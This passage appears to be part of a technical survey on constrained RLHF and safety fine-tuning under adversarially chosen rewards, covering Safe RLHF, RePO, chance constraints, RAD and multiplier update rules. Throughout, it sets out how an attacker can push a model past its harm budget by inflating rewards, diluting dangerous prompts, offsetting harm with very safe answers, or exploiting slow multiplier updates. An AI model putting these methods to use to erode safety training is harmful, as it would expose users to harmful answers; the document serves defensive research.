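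Du and colleagues cap the multiplier in their algorithm at $2\rho$ and keep it from going below 0. They assume that the defender knows a value of $\rho$ at least as large as the bound above, but in practice they choose $\rho$ by trial and error. This may work well when no one has tampered with the reward, but an attacker can change the reward after $\rho$ is chosen. If a defender in the example settled on $\rho = 0.94$ for $R = 1$, the cap would be 1.88, which is too small to offset a reward of 10.

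Some papers leave the reward gap out of the bound. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) gives the bound as $1/\xi$, which can hold only if the reward is scaled so that the gap never exceeds 1. In the example, $1/\xi$ is 20, which is more than enough for $R = 1$ but too low for $R = 30$. The formula can therefore be used with an untrusted reward only if that scale is enforced first.

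The defender can do that by clipping the reward to a fixed range. Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *ConstrainedSQL*, train models to write database queries, with a reward of 1 for a query that returns the correct result and 0 for any other. They point out that a designer can always keep the rewards for text bounded. If an attacker designs the reward, the defender has to impose the bound, and doing so can't loosen the budget because the feasible set doesn't depend on the reward. When all rewards lie between 0 and $M$, the required multiplier is at most

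$$\frac{M + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\xi}.$$

The defender can calculate this before seeing the reward, but it may be far too cautious. In the example, it gives about 200 for $M = 10$, while the defender needs 9.835.

### When the Lagrangian method finds the right answer

The bound on the multiplier assumes strong duality. For any multiplier, the best value of the Lagrangian problem is at least as high as that of the constrained problem, because the term $-\lambda(J_C(\pi) - d)$ is never negative for a feasible policy. Under strong duality, the best multiplier makes the two values equal, and in the example with $R = 1$ both are about 0.046.

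*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) credits the result for standard CMDPs to Altman's 1999 book. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove it for problems with bounded rewards and costs and a policy that satisfies the constraints with some slack. Their proof depends on mixing policies. For any two policies and any weights that add up to 1, some third policy takes each action in each state exactly as often as the weighted average of the two, so its expected reward and cost are also weighted averages. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the budget (its graph never bends upwards), which is enough to make the duality gap zero.

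Mixing is even simpler when the whole response is a single action. If one policy gives a harmful answer 2% of the time and another 8%, choosing between them with a fair coin toss gives one 5% of the time. The argument still holds with a KL penalty, and Huang and colleagues prove strong duality for the KL-penalised problem whenever some policy satisfies the constraint strictly.

Equal values don't guarantee that a solver finds the right policy. Without a KL penalty, the required multiplier in the example is exactly $R$. Both responses then score zero under $r - \lambda c$, so a policy that always gives the harmful answer solves the Lagrangian problem as well as one that gives it 5% of the time. A KL penalty breaks this tie. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that the penalised problem has a single best policy for each multiplier,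 and that with the right multiplier this policy solves the constrained problem. The KL penalty therefore helps the defender, even though it can't enforce the budget by itself.

These proofs assume a policy can assign any probabilities to responses, but training adjusts the weights of a neural network. Averaging the weights of two networks does not usually average their outputs, because the layers of a transformer are nonlinear. If one model gives the harmful answer 2% of the time and another 8%, the model with their averaged weights might give it 1% of the time or 40%. A network with the required mix of their behaviours may not exist within the chosen architecture. If policies can't be mixed, the best reward need not be a concave function of the budget, so there may be no multiplier for which the Lagrangian problem has the same best value as the constrained one.

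The feasible-set argument still holds for networks, because whether a given set of weights meets the budget still depends on the cost and the prompts. But practical methods use a multiplier to search for weights that meet the budget, and without strong duality the best multiplier may lead to a network that exceeds it.

Zhang and colleagues bound the gap between the two problems in terms of $\nu$, which measures how closely a network can imitate any possible policy. The gap is at most

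$$(M + \beta + M\lambda)\,\nu,$$

where $M$ is the largest absolute value of either the reward or the constraint function, and $\lambda$ is the best multiplier for a slightly tightened budget. They argue that $\nu$ should be small for large language models, which can approximate almost any function. This is plausible, but the existence of suitable weights does not mean that training will find them.

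A hostile reward makes this guarantee weaker. For small $\nu$, the bound on the gap in the example is about $1.9\nu$ when $R = 1$ and $108\nu$ when $R = 10$. The theorem also requires some network to have a slack of more than $M\nu$. With $\nu = 0.01$, that threshold is 0.01 for $R = 1$ and 0.1 for $R = 10$, but no policy in the example has a slack above 0.05. So the theorem no longer applies when $R = 10$, even though always refusing is as safe as before. The guarantee weakens partly because it uses the same $M$ for the reward and the constraint. Paternain and colleagues use separate constants in a similar bound, and their bound grows only in proportion to the reward.

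They also tested the theory in a small grid world with a fixed reward and no attacker. An agent had to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal, and the constraint required it to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When a shortest-path algorithm found the best policy for each multiplier, the gap vanished. When they used a single step of ordinary policy training instead, the gap closed more slowly. Restricting the agent to coarser policies widened the gap, and with the coarsest policies the agent couldn't learn to complete the task. Language models are much harder to optimise than this agent, and Li and colleagues note that the usual alternating updates may not converge even in the idealised problem.

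The same relative error in the multiplier causes a larger breach of the constraint as the reward grows. Suppose training in the example stops with a multiplier 5% below the required value. For $R = 1$ the shortfall is about 0.04, and the harmful answer appears 7.4% of the time instead of 5%. For $R = 10$ the shortfall is about 0.49, nearly five times $\beta$, and the harmful answer appears 88% of the time.

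The reward can also affect the limit through errors in learning from data. If the true reward lies between $-R^{\max}$ and $R^{\max}$, one term in the bound that Du and colleagues prove on the excess cost grows roughly as $e^{R^{\max}}/\rho$. Going from a range of 1 to a range of 10 multiplies the exponential part by more than 4,000, while $\rho$ needs to grow only about tenfold. The actual excess may be far smaller than this upper bound, but the bound is useful only if the defender keeps the range of the reward small or has a great deal of data.

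## Choosing what the constraint limits

An exact solution stays within the limit whatever the reward, but the limit may still allow a lot of harm. This is true of any limit that depends only on the policy, the prompts and the cost function, so the defender can choose which feature of the cost to restrict. The choice matters more when the reward is adversarial. Training without an attacker may never come near the worst policies that a constraint allows, but an attacker can write a reward under which one of them scores highest.

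### Two ways to meet an average while causing harm

A limit on the average cost, $\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$, lets answers with negative costs offset harmful ones, as in the earlier toy example. Suppose the responses to 90% of prompts cost $-2$ each and the responses to the other 10% cost $+10$ each. The average is

$$0.9 \times (-2) + 0.1 \times 10 = -0.8,$$

which meets a limit of 0, although one prompt in ten gets a seriously harmful answer. At these costs, the share of harmful answers could rise to about 17% before the average reached zero.

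An attacker can fit more harmful answers under the limit by also rewarding extremely cautious answers to harmless questions. If the safe answers cost $-12$ instead of $-2$, the harmful share can reach about 55%. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured an average cost of $-12.50$ for a model trained with Safe RLHF. They use the term "safety compensation" for very safe answers offsetting harmful ones in the average. In one experiment, they started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. More training under the average limit did not make it safer, but training that penalised each unsafe response did.

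The second way is dilution, which works even without negative costs. Suppose a harmful answer costs 1 and any other answer costs 0. If dangerous prompts make up 5% of the mix, a budget of 0.05 allows harmful answers to all of them. In general, if dangerous prompts are a share $p$ of the mix, a budget of $d$ allows harmful answers to a share $d/p$ of them, capped at 1. To keep harmful answers to 5% of the dangerous prompts in this example, the defender would need a budget of 0.0025.

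If the constraint limits only the average cost $c$ over all prompts, a model can satisfy it while giving harmful answers to a few dangerous prompts. An attacker who supplies prompts can exploit this by adding innocent ones, which lower the average. An attacker who controls only the reward can reward harmful answers to dangerous prompts alone, if the defender's own data contains few of them. The defender can respond by setting a separate limit, $\mathbb{E}[c \mid x \in G] \le d_G$, for each group of prompts $G$, such as questions about weapons. Adding requests for recipes to the training data then leaves the average for weapons questions unchanged. The defender still has to decide which prompts belong in each group and make sure no important group is missing.

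Measuring the average cost more carefully solves neither problem. Even the high-confidence safety test of Chittepu and colleagues checks only the expected cost. The table uses the first example above to compare a limit on expected cost with three alternatives.

| What the constraint limits | Formula | 90% of costs at $-2$, 10% at $+10$ | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | $\mathbb{E}[c] \le d$ | $-0.8$, which meets a limit of 0 | Offset harmful answers with very safe ones, and concentrate harm on rare prompts |
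| Average positive part | $\mathbb{E}[\max(c,0)] \le d$ | 1.0, which breaks a limit of 0.05 | Cause many slight harms or a few severe ones, and concentrate harm on rare prompts |
| Share above a threshold | $\Pr(c > \tau) \le \alpha$ | 10% above zero, which breaks a limit of 5% | Make the allowed failures as severe as possible, and concentrate them on rare prompts |
| Whole distribution | $Q_\pi(q) \le Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)$ for every $q$ | Breaks the limit unless at least 10% of the reference model's responses cost 10 or more | Cause as much harm as the reference model, but on more dangerous prompts |

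The second and third limits are also averages, but of altered costs. The second replaces $c$ with $\max(c,0)$, and the third replaces it with 1 if $c$ exceeds $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The earlier results on strong duality and the size of the multiplier therefore apply to each limit if some policy has an average altered cost strictly below the budget.

### Removing the offset

Peng and colleagues return to the strict limit that Dai and colleagues relaxed, a cost of at most zero for every response. Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost with its positive part. The positive part is never negative, so its average is zero only if the policy never gives a response with a positive cost. They write the problem as

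$$\min_\pi\,\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; -\mathbb{E}[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(c,0)\big].$$

In each round of training, the policy responds to a batch of prompts, and the algorithm checks the cost of each response. If the cost is zero or less, the update uses only the reward. If the cost is above zero, the update uses $(r - \lambda c)/(1+\lambda)$. A response with a cost of $-12$ therefore cannot offset the cost of a harmful response.

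A budget of zero leaves no slack, so strong duality is likely to fail. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and treat $\lambda$ as a penalty weight that only rises, up to a cap, instead of a Lagrange multiplier. No finite weight removes all harm from a KL-penalised policy. In the earlier example, where the reference model gives the harmful answer 1% of the time and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of $R + 0.23$ lowers that rate to 0.1% and a weight of $R + 0.46$ lowers it to 0.01%. A capped weight therefore fails against a large reward, just as a capped multiplier does.

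RePO also does little about dilution. Its weight rises in proportion to the average positive part of the cost in each batch. If only 5% of the prompts get harmful answers, the weight rises a twentieth as fast as if all of them did.

The positive part has to be taken before averaging. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, take it afterwards, with the penalty $\lambda \max(\mathbb{E}[c] - d,\, 0)$. With a limit of 0, this penalty is zero for the first example because the average cost is $-0.8$. Their costs lie between 0 and 1, which rules out large negative costs, but responses below the limit can still offset those above it. They acknowledge that their objective enforces safety only on average, and argue that a limit on every response would make optimisation brittle.

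Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which applies direct preference optimisation to safety and helpfulness one after the other. They used two small models, Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B.

| Starting model | Training | Change in average reward | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | n/a | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
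| | Safe RLHF | $-0.71$ | $-12.50$ | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| | SACPO | $-0.19$ | $-8.32$ | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| | RePO | $+1.01$ | $-13.85$ | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | n/a | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| | Safe RLHF | $-1.20$ | $-6.92$ | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| | SACPO | $+2.90$ | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| | RePO | $+0.16$ | $-12.43$ | 91.46% | 68.60% |

Safe RLHF brought the average cost of Llama3.2-3B well below zero, yet about 23% of the responses were still unsafe. RePO cut the unsafe share to less than 9% without lowering the average reward. However, the cost model that produced the cost figures also guided the training. GPT-4 judged a different set of prompts and considered far fewer of RePO's responses safe, though it also ranked RePO first for both language models.

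Peng and colleagues attribute RePO's advantage over Safe RLHF to the positive part. But RePO's penalty weight never falls, while Safe RLHF's can, so some of that advantage may come from a heavier penalty. No attacker influenced the reward in these experiments.

### Limiting the share of failures

A limit on the average positive part counts one response with a cost of 10 the same as a hundred responses with a cost of 0.1. A defender who wants to limit the number of failures can instead use a chance constraint, which limits the probability that the cost exceeds a threshold.

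*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that a limit on the average loss of safety can allow many failures. Let $Z \ge 0$ be the amount by which a model's safety has worsened on an example, and suppose the average of $Z$ may not exceed $\mu$. If $\alpha\tau < \mu$, then $Z$ can exceed $\tau$ on a share $\alpha$ of the examples without breaking the limit. The proof sets $Z$ slightly above $\tau$ on that share and to zero elsewhere. For instance, with an average limit of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.1, 40% of the examples could worsen by 0.12 each if the rest did not worsen, because the average would be 0.048.

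When $Z$ can't be negative, the average puts some limit on the share of failures. By Markov's inequality, the share above $\tau$ is at most $\mu/\tau$, which is 50% in this example. This bound doesn't hold if $Z$ can be negative, because improvements elsewhere can offset the failures.

For single responses, a chance constraint is no harder to handle in theory than an average. It becomes harder when harm builds up over several steps, as it might in a conversation. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, study limits of the form

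$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t) \le d\Big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Whether the next action breaks this limit depends on the cost so far, so the usual calculation with expected costs no longer works. Lu and Yi keep track of the remaining budget and calculate, backwards from the last step, an upper bound on the chance of exceeding it. With high probability, the bounds hold for all the policies they consider at once, including one chosen after seeing the data. An attacker's reward could therefore influence which approved policy training selects without making the approval wrong. Their proof covers small decision problems with known costs, not language models.

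### A correction that grows with the attack

Entesari and Fazlyab apply a chance constraint to the fine-tuning of language models. They start from a set of dangerous prompts with safe answers, and measure how much less likely each safe answer has become since fine-tuning began:

$$\Delta_i = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i).$$

If $\Delta_i = 0.1$, the model is about 10% less likely to give that safe answer. The constraint allows at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples to have $\Delta_i > \tau$.

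Counting failures gives training no useful gradient, because a small change in the model usually leaves the count unchanged. They therefore replace the count with a smooth or sloping function that is never smaller. Their experiments use a ramp, so the constraint becomes

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max\big(1 + k(\Delta_i - \tau),\, 0\big) - \alpha \le 0.$$

The number $k$ sets how steep the ramp is. Any example with $\Delta_i > \tau$ adds more than 1 to the sum, so meeting this constraint guarantees that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples fail.

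The main experiments use $\tau = 0.1$, $k = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. The ramp then simplifies to $10\max(\Delta_i, 0)$, so the constraint requires the average of $\max(\Delta_i, 0)$ to be at most 0.005. This limit on a rectified average guarantees the chance constraint but is stricter. If 10% of the examples worsened by 0.06 each and the rest did not worsen, the average would be 0.006, which exceeds the limit even though no example crossed the threshold.

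The method then corrects each training step. Let $u$ be the gradient of the task loss and $v$ the gradient of $g$. Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction $-u$. Entesari and Fazlyab use the closest direction $s$ that satisfies $v \cdot s \le -\kappa g$, where $\kappa$ controls how quickly $g$ may approach the limit or must return to it. The solution is

$$s = -u - \lambda^* v, \qquad \lambda^* = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{-v \cdot u + \kappa g}{\|v\|^2}\right).$$

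If the ordinary step already satisfies the condition, $\lambda^*$ is zero and the step is unchanged. Otherwise, substituting the formula for $\lambda^*$ into $v \cdot s$ gives exactly $-\kappa g$, whatever the size of the task gradient. Suppose $g = 0$, $v$ has length 1 and the ordinary step would raise $g$ at a rate of 3. The correction then has a weight of 3. If the attacker makes the task gradient ten times larger, the weight becomes 30 in the same step, whereas an ordinary Lagrange multiplier starts to rise only after the measured cost has exceeded the budget.

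The exact result holds for very small steps and exact gradients. In practice, Entesari and Fazlyab used only ten safety examples per step. They warn that sampling noise can cause violations and suggest adding a safety buffer. They also trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the update to each weight, so the actual step may not satisfy the inequality.

### What the fine-tuning experiments found

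Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first trained each model on 5,000 question-and-answer pairs labelled safe and used the resulting model as the reference. They then fine-tuned it to classify the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), sort news by topic (AG News) or solve school maths problems (GSM8K). Half of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful questions with harmful answers. To measure harm, they ran a safety classifier on the models' responses to 700 new harmful prompts.

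The trade-off is clearest on the maths task. Each cell gives the share of harmful responses, then task accuracy. The figures after fine-tuning are averages over three runs.

| Defence, tested on GSM8K | Qwen-3.5-4B | Qwen-3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, before the attack | 35.0% / 17.0% | 54.6% / 25.0% | 78.6% / 17.5% |
| No defence | 63.7% / 63.3% | 68.1% / 30.0% | 89.4% / 35.5% |
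| Lisa | 53.2% / 29.0% | 62.2% / 51.7% | 84.8% / 42.7% |
| SafeGrad | 49.5% / 54.2% | 61.3% / 31.7% | 82.4% / 35.8% |
| AsFT | 34.8% / 13.8% | 52.9% / 23.5% | 79.6% / 20.5% |
| SafeLoRA | 35.8% / 13.5% | 50.1% / 25.8% | 77.8% / 17.3% |
| Chance constraint | 36.0% / 26.7% | 54.8% / 32.5% | 79.4% / 26.8% |

The chance constraint kept harm within about a percentage point of the reference model while improving accuracy. AsFT and SafeLoRA did about as well on harm, but improved maths accuracy less. The three defences not shown (Vaccine, Booster and SaLoRA) left harm at least five points above the reference model. Accuracy varied a lot between runs, so the chance constraint's small lead over undefended training on Qwen-3.5-9B may be noise.

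On the other two tasks, the chance constraint again kept harm near the reference level, with accuracies between 90% and 99%. For Qwen-3.5-4B on film reviews, raising the harmful share of the training data from 5% to 50% increased harmful responses from 31.1% to 34.0% with the constraint, and from 42.5% to 54.6% without a defence.

Entesari and Fazlyab also kept the constraint on Qwen-3.5-4B but replaced the gradient correction with an adjusted multiplier. With the multiplier, harm was higher on the maths task (38.0% instead of 30.3%), slightly higher on news, and almost the same on film reviews. This suggests the correction itself can help.

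The constraint limits how much worse the model becomes than the reference model, so a model that starts out harmful may remain so. The initial safety training raised Llama's rate of harmful responses from 55.3% to 78.6%, and the chance constraint then kept it at roughly that level.

A different kind of safety training, called Antibody, produced a safer reference model, a version of Qwen-3.5-4B that gave harmful responses to 20.4% of prompts. Fine-tuning this model on film reviews raised the rate to 37.8% under the chance constraint, compared with 27.3% under Antibody's own defence. Entesari and Fazlyab say that the constraint's measure, the likelihood of fixed safe answers, evidently didn't capture all of the extra safety. They also say that they had not retuned the settings for this model.

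All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from fixed examples. The gradient correction might also work against an adversarial reward, because the formula works with any task gradient, but this is an inference. In reinforcement learning, the model's own responses change during training, and an attacker can use large rewards to produce far larger gradients than those in these experiments. If the task gradient became ten times larger and nothing rescaled the step, the error from treating $g$ as linear could grow about a hundredfold. A defender would therefore need to limit the reward or the size of each step. Entesari and Fazlyab leave a chance constraint on the model's own responses to future work.

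### Limiting the whole distribution

A chance constraint treats every failure above its threshold alike. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the trained model's full distribution of costs with the reference model's. Let $Q_\pi(q)$ and $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)$ be the trained and reference models' costs at quantile $q$, so that the cost at $q = 0.9$ separates the worst 10% of a model's responses from the rest. The trained model's costs are stochastically smaller if $Q_\pi(q) \le Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)$ for every $q$. This condition is the same as a chance constraint at every threshold, with the reference model's failure rates as the limits.

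Adding innocent prompts helps an attacker less here, because they also lower the reference model's failure rates. But the comparison pools harm across all prompts. If the reference model gives harmful answers to a random 5% of prompts, the trained model could give equally harmful answers to the most dangerous 5% and still pass the comparison.

This full condition is hard to optimise, so the training method, called RAD, uses a looser one:

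$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q),\, 0\big)\,dq \;\ge\; m.$$

The weights $w(q)$ determine which parts of the distribution matter most, and $m$ is the required improvement. The formula counts improvements but ignores any quantile where the trained model is worse. Suppose every response from the reference model costs 0, while 90% of the trained model's responses cost $-12$ and 10% cost $+10$. With equal weights, the improvement is 10.8, which meets the requirement of 10 that Chittepu and colleagues used. But the average cost falls by 9.8, so the trained model would fail a limit of $-10$ on average cost.

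In fact, with equal weights, any policy that lowers the average cost by $m$ also meets RAD's condition, so RAD's condition is the looser of the two. Chittepu and colleagues note that their guarantee of a lower risk depends on the ignored part vanishing, and say that it typically approaches zero during training. An attacker could reward exactly the responses that keep it large. A defender who wants to rule this out should limit the ignored part directly:

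$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_\pi(q) - Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q),\, 0\big)\,dq \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

Putting all the weight on the worst responses also helps. The average cost of the worst responses, such as the worst 10%, is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). In the example above, RAD with these weights would find no improvement and reject the policy. However, a large improvement in the less severe responses within that 10% could still hide a few very severe failures.

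Chittepu and colleagues tested RAD on Qwen2.5-3B with rewards that no attacker had influenced. According to the cost model, 93% of responses were safe after Safe RLHF, 92% after RAD with equal weights and 97% after RAD with CVaR weights. On HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini preferred the CVaR version in 28.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. These shares varied by more than six points between runs, so the difference is weak evidence that the CVaR version is safer. The reward model also rated the CVaR version as less helpful than Safe RLHF.

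## Setting and updating the multiplier

A Lagrangian method enforces its limit through the multiplier, whichever feature of the cost the defender restricts. An attacker can get past the limit by making the reward too large for the multiplier to offset, or by raising the reward faster than the multiplier can increase. The difficulty of either attack depends on how the training code sets and updates the multiplier.

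### The training loop

Safe RLHF repeats four steps:

1. The policy generates two responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model and the cost model score every response.
3. PPO updates the policy to raise $(r - \lambda c)/(1 + \lambda)$, minus the KL penalty. The same update includes some ordinary training on instruction-following examples, so that the model doesn't forget how to follow instructions.
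4. The code updates the multiplier, using a moving average of the cost.

In an appendix, Dai and colleagues give the exact rule for the last step. With the budget written as $d$, it is

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(J_C - d),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Updating the logarithm keeps the multiplier above zero. The extra factor of $\lambda_k$ appears because the rule follows the slope of $\lambda(J_C - d)$ with respect to $\ln\lambda$, and it makes a small multiplier slow to move. If the average cost is 1 above the budget and $\alpha = 0.01$, a multiplier of 1 grows by about 1% in one update, while a multiplier of 0.1 grows by only 0.1%.

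In the first round of Safe RLHF, the multiplier started at 1, with a step size of 0.01 and a budget of 0. In the later rounds, Dai and colleagues raised the step size to 0.04 and lowered the budget to $-3$. They changed other settings too, so their results don't show what the larger step did.

Dividing by $1 + \lambda$ also strengthens the KL penalty as the multiplier rises, because it gives the same best policy as maximising $r - \lambda c$ with a KL penalty of weight $(1+\lambda)\beta/2$. This lowers the required multiplier only slightly in the earlier two-response example, where the attacker sets the reward $R$ of a harmful answer and the budget allows that answer 5% of the time. For $R = 10$, Safe RLHF's version needs a multiplier of about 9.16 instead of 9.835, and the required multiplier still grows roughly in proportion to $R$.

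### Fixed weights

A developer could avoid updating the multiplier by choosing one weight, $\nu$, and training on $r - \nu c$ throughout. Dai and colleagues tried this with weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting models with the original Alpaca-7B. The two lowest weights favoured helpfulness at the expense of safety, and the three highest did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 came closer to a balance but improved the model less than updating the multiplier did.

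All seven runs used a reward model that no attacker had influenced. If an attacker sets the scale of the reward, a fixed weight fails in the same way as a capped multiplier. In the example, a weight of 2 keeps the harmful answer within 5% only until $R$ reaches 2.165. A weight of 100 would keep it within 5% until $R$ was slightly above 100, but Dai and colleagues found that a weight that large reduced helpfulness too much even without an attacker.

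### How long the multiplier takes to catch up

An adjusted multiplier can rise with the reward, but this takes time. The textbook rule adds the excess cost directly:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\big).$$

In the example, the cost is at most 1 and the budget is 0.05, so the excess is at most 0.95. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the multiplier rises by at most 0.0095 per update. Raising it from 1 to 10 therefore takes at least 948 updates ($9/0.0095$, rounded up). Safe RLHF's rule can be faster or much slower, depending on where the multiplier starts.

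| Starting multiplier | Updates to reach 10, textbook rule | Updates to reach 10, Safe RLHF's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 948 | 96 |
| 0.1 | 1,043 | 1,045 |
| 0.01 | 1,052 | About 10,500 |

These times are minimums because the calculation assumes that every response is harmful and that the code detects the harm immediately. A moving average adds to the delay.

The constraint has little effect for most of this time. When $R = 10$, the best policy for any multiplier up to 9 gives the harmful answer more than 99.5% of the time, and the textbook rule needs 843 updates to raise the multiplier from 1 to 9. A real policy also takes time to learn, so it wouldn't become this harmful immediately. But a customer who can stop the run and keep the latest model can do so before the multiplier is large enough to prevent the harmful answer.

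An attacker who can change the reward during the run can start with an honest reward and raise it later. The multiplier falls while the average cost is below the budget, so it then takes longer to rise when the attack begins. How fast it falls depends on the scale of the cost. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and the budget is 0.05, the average cost can be at most 0.05 below the budget, and Safe RLHF's rule with $\alpha = 0.01$ would need about 18,000 updates to lower the multiplier from 1 to 0.1. However, Safe RLHF's cost model can give costs far below zero. With an average cost of $-12$, a budget of $-3$ and a step size of 0.04, the same fall takes 24 updates.

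A lower bound on the multiplier would prevent this. If the defender knows that $R$ can't exceed 1, keeping the multiplier at 0.835 or above removes the delay in the example. The bound makes the model somewhat less helpful when nobody has tampered with the reward, because training then penalises every response that has a positive cost, even if the average cost is well within the budget.

### Limiting the size of the reward

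The floor works only if the reward has a known upper limit. The defender can impose one by clipping the reward between 0 and $M$. With $M = 1$, the textbook rule can raise the multiplier from zero to the required value in 88 updates, compared with 1,036 for an unclipped reward of 10.

Clipping can also damage honest rewards. If a customer scores responses from 0 to 100 and the provider clips at 1, scores of 2 and 90 both become 1. The provider can instead ask for the range in advance and divide by it before clipping, which preserves the order of the scores but shrinks the gaps between them. A gap of 5 points becomes 0.05. With $\beta = 0.1$, this multiplies the ratio of the better response's probability to the other's under the reference model by only about 1.65, so the policy would learn much less from the customer's scores.

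Another option is to normalise the reward within each group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, as GRPO already does. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) gives the formula:

$$z_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Multiplying every reward by a million leaves the normalised scores unchanged.

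No normalised score can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$. The scores in a group sum to zero, and their squares sum to $G$. If one score is $z$, the other $G-1$ scores sum to $-z$, so their squares sum to at least $z^2/(G-1)$. Therefore $z^2 + z^2/(G-1) \le G$, which gives $z^2 \le G-1$. For a group of 24, the limit is about 4.8.

This protects the constraint only if the code normalises the reward and the cost separately. Suppose the multiplier is 5 and one response in a group of 24 is harmful. The harmful response has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, and the other 23 have rewards and costs of 0.

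- If the code combines them first, the harmful response has $r - 5c = 5$ and the others have 0. Normalising then gives the harmful response a score of $+4.8$, and training makes it more likely.
- If the code normalises them separately, the harmful response has a normalised reward of 4.8 and a normalised cost of 4.8. Its combined score is $4.8 - 5 \times 4.8 = -19.2$, and training makes it less likely.

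With separate normalisation, any multiplier above 1 discourages the harmful response in this group, however large that response's raw reward. Girgis and de Schaetzen also normalise separately, for a related reason. If the code combines the scores before normalising, they share one standard deviation. This standard deviation changes with the multipliers, so the effect of each multiplier depends on all the scores and multipliers. Normalising each score separately avoids this, so each multiplier applies at the value it was set to.

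Normalisation also has drawbacks. It gives trivial differences between honest rewards as much weight as large ones, so it can amplify noise. It can also weaken the cost signal. If half of the responses in a group are harmful and equally costly, each has a normalised cost of only 1, while the normalised reward of any one of them may be as high as 4.8. The multiplier may then have to reach 4.8. If all the responses in the group are equally harmful, their normalised costs are all zero, and only the reward distinguishes them. The defender must keep the raw costs for updating the multiplier, because normalised costs always average zero and can't show whether the policy meets the budget.

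### Caps, faster updates and saved checkpoints

Once the reward has a limit, the defender can use the earlier bound to calculate a cap for the multiplier from that limit and the slack. In the example, a reward limit of 1 gives a cap of about 20. The defender should measure the slack on a real model that refuses dangerous requests, since overestimating it could make the cap too low.

A high cap lets the multiplier overshoot. Under Safe RLHF's rule, a multiplier that took 96 updates to go from 1 to 10 passes 100 after only 11 more if every response is still harmful. Under the textbook rule, the multiplier rises more steadily but can fall very slowly. With costs between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.05, it falls by at most 0.0005 per update, so going from 20 back to 0.835 takes more than 38,000 updates. During that time, training would reject useful answers that have even a small cost.

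Raising the step size shortens the delay. With $\alpha = 1$, the textbook rule can go from 1 to 10 in 10 updates. But the code estimates the average cost from a limited number of rollouts, and a larger step magnifies the sampling error in that estimate. If the true rate of harmful answers is 5% and the batch has 64 responses, the measured rate typically varies by about 2.7 percentage points. An error of that size moves the multiplier by 0.027 when $\alpha = 1$, which is tolerable in the example. When $\alpha = 10$, it moves the multiplier by 0.27, enough to change the best policy's odds of giving the harmful answer by a factor of about 15. Larger batches reduce the error but take more computation. The gradient correction of Entesari and Fazlyab avoids the delay by recalculating its weight at every step, though sampling error affects it too.

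A defender can also accept that the policy will sometimes exceed the budget during training, save checkpoints, and keep only those that meet the budget. This protects users as long as nobody can obtain or use the rejected checkpoints. Each checkpoint needs a safety test, and some that exceed the budget will pass by luck. If the budget allows 5% harmful answers, a checkpoint that gives them 7% of the time has about a 29% chance of passing a test on 100 prompts. If the defender tests five such checkpoints independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 82%. The defender should therefore test the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts.

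### A fixed penalty instead of a multiplier

Pandit and colleagues claim that their method, Certifiable Safe RLHF, can guarantee that the policy stays within the limit without any multiplier updates. It maximises

$$J_R(\pi) - w\,\max\big(J_C(\pi) - d,\; 0\big),$$

with a penalty weight $w$ that the developer sets once.

Unlike a large fixed weight on the cost itself, an unnecessarily large weight on this penalty doesn't, in theory, make the policy more cautious, because the penalty is zero within the budget. In the example with $R = 10$, any $w$ above 9.835 leaves the probability of the harmful answer at exactly 5%, while training on $r - 20c$ would almost eliminate it. A defender can therefore choose a large $w$ without giving up the reward that the budget allows.

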